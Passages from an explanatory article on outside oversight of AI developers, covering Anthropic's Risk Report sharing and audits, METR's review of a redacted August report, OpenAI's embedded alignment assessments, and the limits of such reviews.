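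Anthropic responds by letting more people see the evidence. It shares each complete Risk Report with at least 200 employees, protects staff who report violations, and promises not to use contracts to stop anyone from raising safety concerns. Outside reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and the Trust has to approve them. About once a year, Anthropic will also pay for an outside check of whether it followed its own procedures. The check covers only that, so a company could pass it after making a bad decision.

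Under such terms, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR kept the right to say that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. Without that right, readers would not have known that the two versions of the August report differed. OpenAI began a similar programme in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors of the alignment of OpenAI's models and of the company's safeguards and monitoring. The arrangements include a secure workspace on OpenAI's premises, a way to resolve disputes, and rules on conflicts of interest.

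Such reviewers depend on the companies for access, and the same few organisations do many of the reviews. METR has now assessed both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a mistake in its method could affect the public's view of both. More importantly, the reviewers cannot stop a release. METR published its criticism of the August report almost twelve weeks after the report appeared, and nearly four months after the cutoff date for the models the report covered.
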